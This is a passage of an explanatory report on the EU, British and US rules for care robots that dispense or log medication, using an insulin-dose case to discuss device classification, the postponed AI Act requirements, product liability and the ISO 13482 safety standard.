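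The robot in the insulin case is in the middle row. Its program does more than store data, because it turns a sensor reading into a statement about treatment. This weakens any argument from its maker that the log is only a diary, and adverts promising safer diabetes care would weaken it further.

The risk class of medical software determines who checks it before sale. Software that provides information for treatment decisions is in class IIa, or in IIb or III if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A log that doctors use to set insulin doses could plausibly be in class IIb or III. Makers mostly certify class I products themselves, but an independent organisation called a notified body must assess products in class IIa or higher. In every class, makers must evaluate the clinical evidence, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents.

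These rules may soon change. The European Commission proposed a revision in December 2025 that would lower the risk class of some software, according to Mondaq's *MDR/IVDR*. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. The committee wants to let makers release some updates without repeating the full assessment. That would speed up repairs, but an update to the program that decides whether a dose was taken shouldn't qualify, because staff might not notice if it made the program less accurate. The Council of the European Union reported in June that the Parliament was aiming to vote early in 2027.

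### The postponed AI rules

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were due to start applying in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July 2026 according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), postponed them. The new date depends on the robot:

| Robot | When the AI requirements apply |
|---|---|
| Dispenser that follows a fixed timer | Probably never, since a simple timer isn't an AI system |
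| Robot that infers emotions from a face or voice | 2 December 2027 |
| AI medical device that needs a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| Mobile robot that isn't a medical device, with AI as a safety component | By 2 August 2028, through machinery law |

So a robot that guesses from a resident's face whether she is sad will face these requirements eight months before one that decides whether she has had her insulin. (The Act doesn't count pain as an emotion.)

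The last row reflects a late change, in which the Digital Omnibus took machinery out of the AI Act's direct requirements for high-risk products. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law, but the EU's new Machinery Regulation, which replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027, will apply for about 18 months without them. Medical devices didn't get this exemption. As Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* explains, they got a narrower mechanism for removing requirements that duplicate device law.

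#### Ways to avoid the requirements

When AI is only one part of a product, the high-risk requirements apply if that part is a "safety component" and the product needs a notified body's assessment. The Digital Omnibus narrowed the first condition. A component now has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and software solely for user assistance or convenience doesn't count.

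The maker of a missed-dose alert could describe it as a convenience for busy staff or as a protection against missed insulin, and has an obvious reason to choose the first. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out that AI still qualifies if its failure would endanger health. A regulator could reasonably apply that to an insulin alert, however the maker describes it.

The second condition means that the proposed revision of device law, though meant to reduce paperwork, could also remove protections under the AI Act. If the revision moved a robot's software from class IIa to class I, the robot would no longer need assessment by a notified body, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to it.

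A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A care home could therefore buy a new robot in 2031 that has never had to meet them. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are older models. This deadline should cover many robots in Nordic home care, which municipalities and other public bodies mostly run, but not those sold only to private homes.

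### Who compensates the resident?

A resident who sues for negligence must show that somebody was careless. Under product liability law, she must show that the product was defective and that the defect harmed her. The EU's new Product Liability Directive updates that law for software and covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) brought that date forward by one day.

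Robots already in care homes stay under the 1985 rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, according to Product Law Perspective (2026). This gives homes another reason to record software versions, because the date of an update could determine which law applies.

The new directive would help the resident in the insulin case in several ways:

- The software supplier counts as a manufacturer, as DataGuidance's *EU* notes, so she could claim against it as well as the robot's maker. Under the old rules, lawyers disagree about whether software on its own is a product at all.
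- Online services can count as part of the robot. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, which gives the wording of the original proposal, uses the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. A remote service that classifies doses as taken or missed is very similar.
- Psychological harm is covered, according to Covington (2025). She might be well again within a day but too frightened to inject herself.
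- Companies can't use a contract to exclude their liability, and failing to provide security updates can make a product defective, as Reed Smith explains.

Her case would also be easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses or if the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

Under the directive, if a defect and a carer's mistake together cause harm, the carer's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the resident. The manufacturer can still try to recover some of the money from the care home under national law, but the resident doesn't have to wait for them to settle who was to blame.

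She would still have to persuade a court that the robot was defective. Courts must consider the needs of the people a product is meant for, and whether a product meant to prevent harm failed to do so. Both points help her case if the maker sold the robot as a safeguard for forgetful people with diabetes, but her case is weaker if it was sold as a companion.

The directive doesn't cover careless use of a sound product. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims involving AI easier, but later withdrew it. A claim that the home was wrong to stop watching injections therefore depends on each country's own law. Taylor Wessing thinks the withdrawal makes the product rules more important (*New product liability risks for AI products*).

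### Britain

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. The manufacturer's intended purpose matters here too, but the rules derive from older EU directives and put much medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify it themselves. The MHRA has long planned to move more software into higher classes. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stricter duties to monitor devices after sale.

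The MHRA regulates the robot, while in England the CQC regulates the care provider. Providers must manage medicines safely, use safe equipment safely and keep accurate records. The CQC can prosecute a provider whose unsafe care causes avoidable harm. It doesn't approve robots, so after the insulin case its inspectors would ask why the home let this resident use one and how staff checked the record, and the supplier's assurance of accuracy would be a poor answer.

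Two clinical safety standards apply to health software in the NHS and publicly funded social care in England, even if the software isn't a medical device. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the organisation that deploys the software. Both organisations must assess the hazards, write a safety case and appoint a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician. This division of work is sensible, but a residential home without nurses may not employ anyone qualified for that role.

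The EU's new liability directive doesn't apply in Great Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 still follows the old one. If a faulty online service harmed residents in Leeds and Lyon in 2028, the resident in Lyon could have the stronger claim. The Law Commission began reviewing the British rules in 2025.

### The United States

American law is clearer about medication robots. Since 2007 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had a category called "remote medication management system" for machines that store prescribed medicines, let a health professional set the schedule remotely, notify the patient, release each dose on the patient's command and record what happened. These are class II devices, the middle of three risk classes, and have their own special requirements.

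The FDA has generally not regulated simple reminder apps. Software that advises on treatment can also fall outside device law, but only if it advises health professionals and they can check the basis of its recommendations themselves. Software that gives the same advice to a resident or her daughter isn't exempt.

Where the resident lives affects whether the FDA hears about a failure. When a medical device may have caused a death or serious injury, a nursing home must tell the manufacturer, and it must also tell the FDA about a death. Families don't have to report anything, so a fault that harms people in their own homes could take longer to discover. Separate federal rules require nursing homes to keep residents free of significant medication errors, and this duty still applies if the home buys a robot.

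### What ISO 13482 covers

Meeting ISO 13482, the international safety standard for care robots, does not guarantee that a robot makes safe decisions about medicines. The edition in force, ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), covers personal care robots, chiefly those that run errands around the home, physically assist people or carry them. It excludes "robots as medical devices".

The hazards in ISO 13482 include incorrect autonomous decisions, but these are mainly decisions about physical safety, so a missed insulin dose may not be covered. *Taking control* gives the example of a robot that carries people, which should check that its passenger is properly seated before it moves off. A companion report, BSI's *Robotics. Application of ISO 13482. Safety-related test methods*, describes tests of how reliable such decisions are.

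In June 2026, ISO's *Robotics* listed a second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), covers stationary robots for the first time and adds requirements on cybersecurity and data privacy. It has about eight pages on how robots move and about one on their autonomous decisions. It still excludes medical devices, so it could cover a dispenser sold as a household convenience but not the same dispenser sold as a medical device.

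A manufacturer can use ISO 13482 to help show that a robot won't knock a resident over, but it needs other evidence that the robot is right to record a dose or call a nurse. Winfield and colleagues point out that the standard doesn't deal with ethical hazards either. Britain has separate guidance on these hazards, BS 8611, but it isn't a code of practice.

### A companion whose records guide care

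Suppose a company sells a talking robot as a companion that also reminds people about meals and tablets. The company makes no medical claims, so the robot probably isn't a medical device. Every morning the robot asks a resident whether she has had her insulin and stores her answer. The care provider copies these answers into her care record, and her GP uses the record to set her dose. No one has had to show that the answers are reliable enough to use for setting an insulin dose.

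The answers GenieConnect collects already inform care decisions. The legal status of any such robot depends on its maker's stated purpose, even though it is how people use the answers that determines the risk to the resident.

The maker in this example could argue, with some justification, that it never meant doctors to rely on the robot. But if its salespeople show care managers a chart of "medication adherence", that is evidence of a medical purpose, even if the small print denies it. The care provider takes a risk too. Under the AI Act, an organisation that gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk can take on the legal duties of the system's provider. A care home could do this by connecting two computer systems, without realising it had changed anything important.

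Regulators could help by publicly settling which borderline products are medical devices. The Commission's proposal would have national authorities coordinate these decisions and publish the results. Mondaq's *How Will The EU Parliament Shape The MDR/IVDR Revision* describes a July 2026 draft report in the Parliament that would let the Commission decide for the whole EU whether a product already on the market is a medical device. Neither change would reveal that a care home had begun to use a companion robot's answers as a medical record, because that happens after the sale.

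Without waiting for the law, care providers can require every entry about a medicine to show its source, such as "resident said yes", "pen removed" or "carer watched injection". A GP who saw "pen removed" 30 times in a month, and never "carer watched injection", would probably ask about missed injections before raising the dose.
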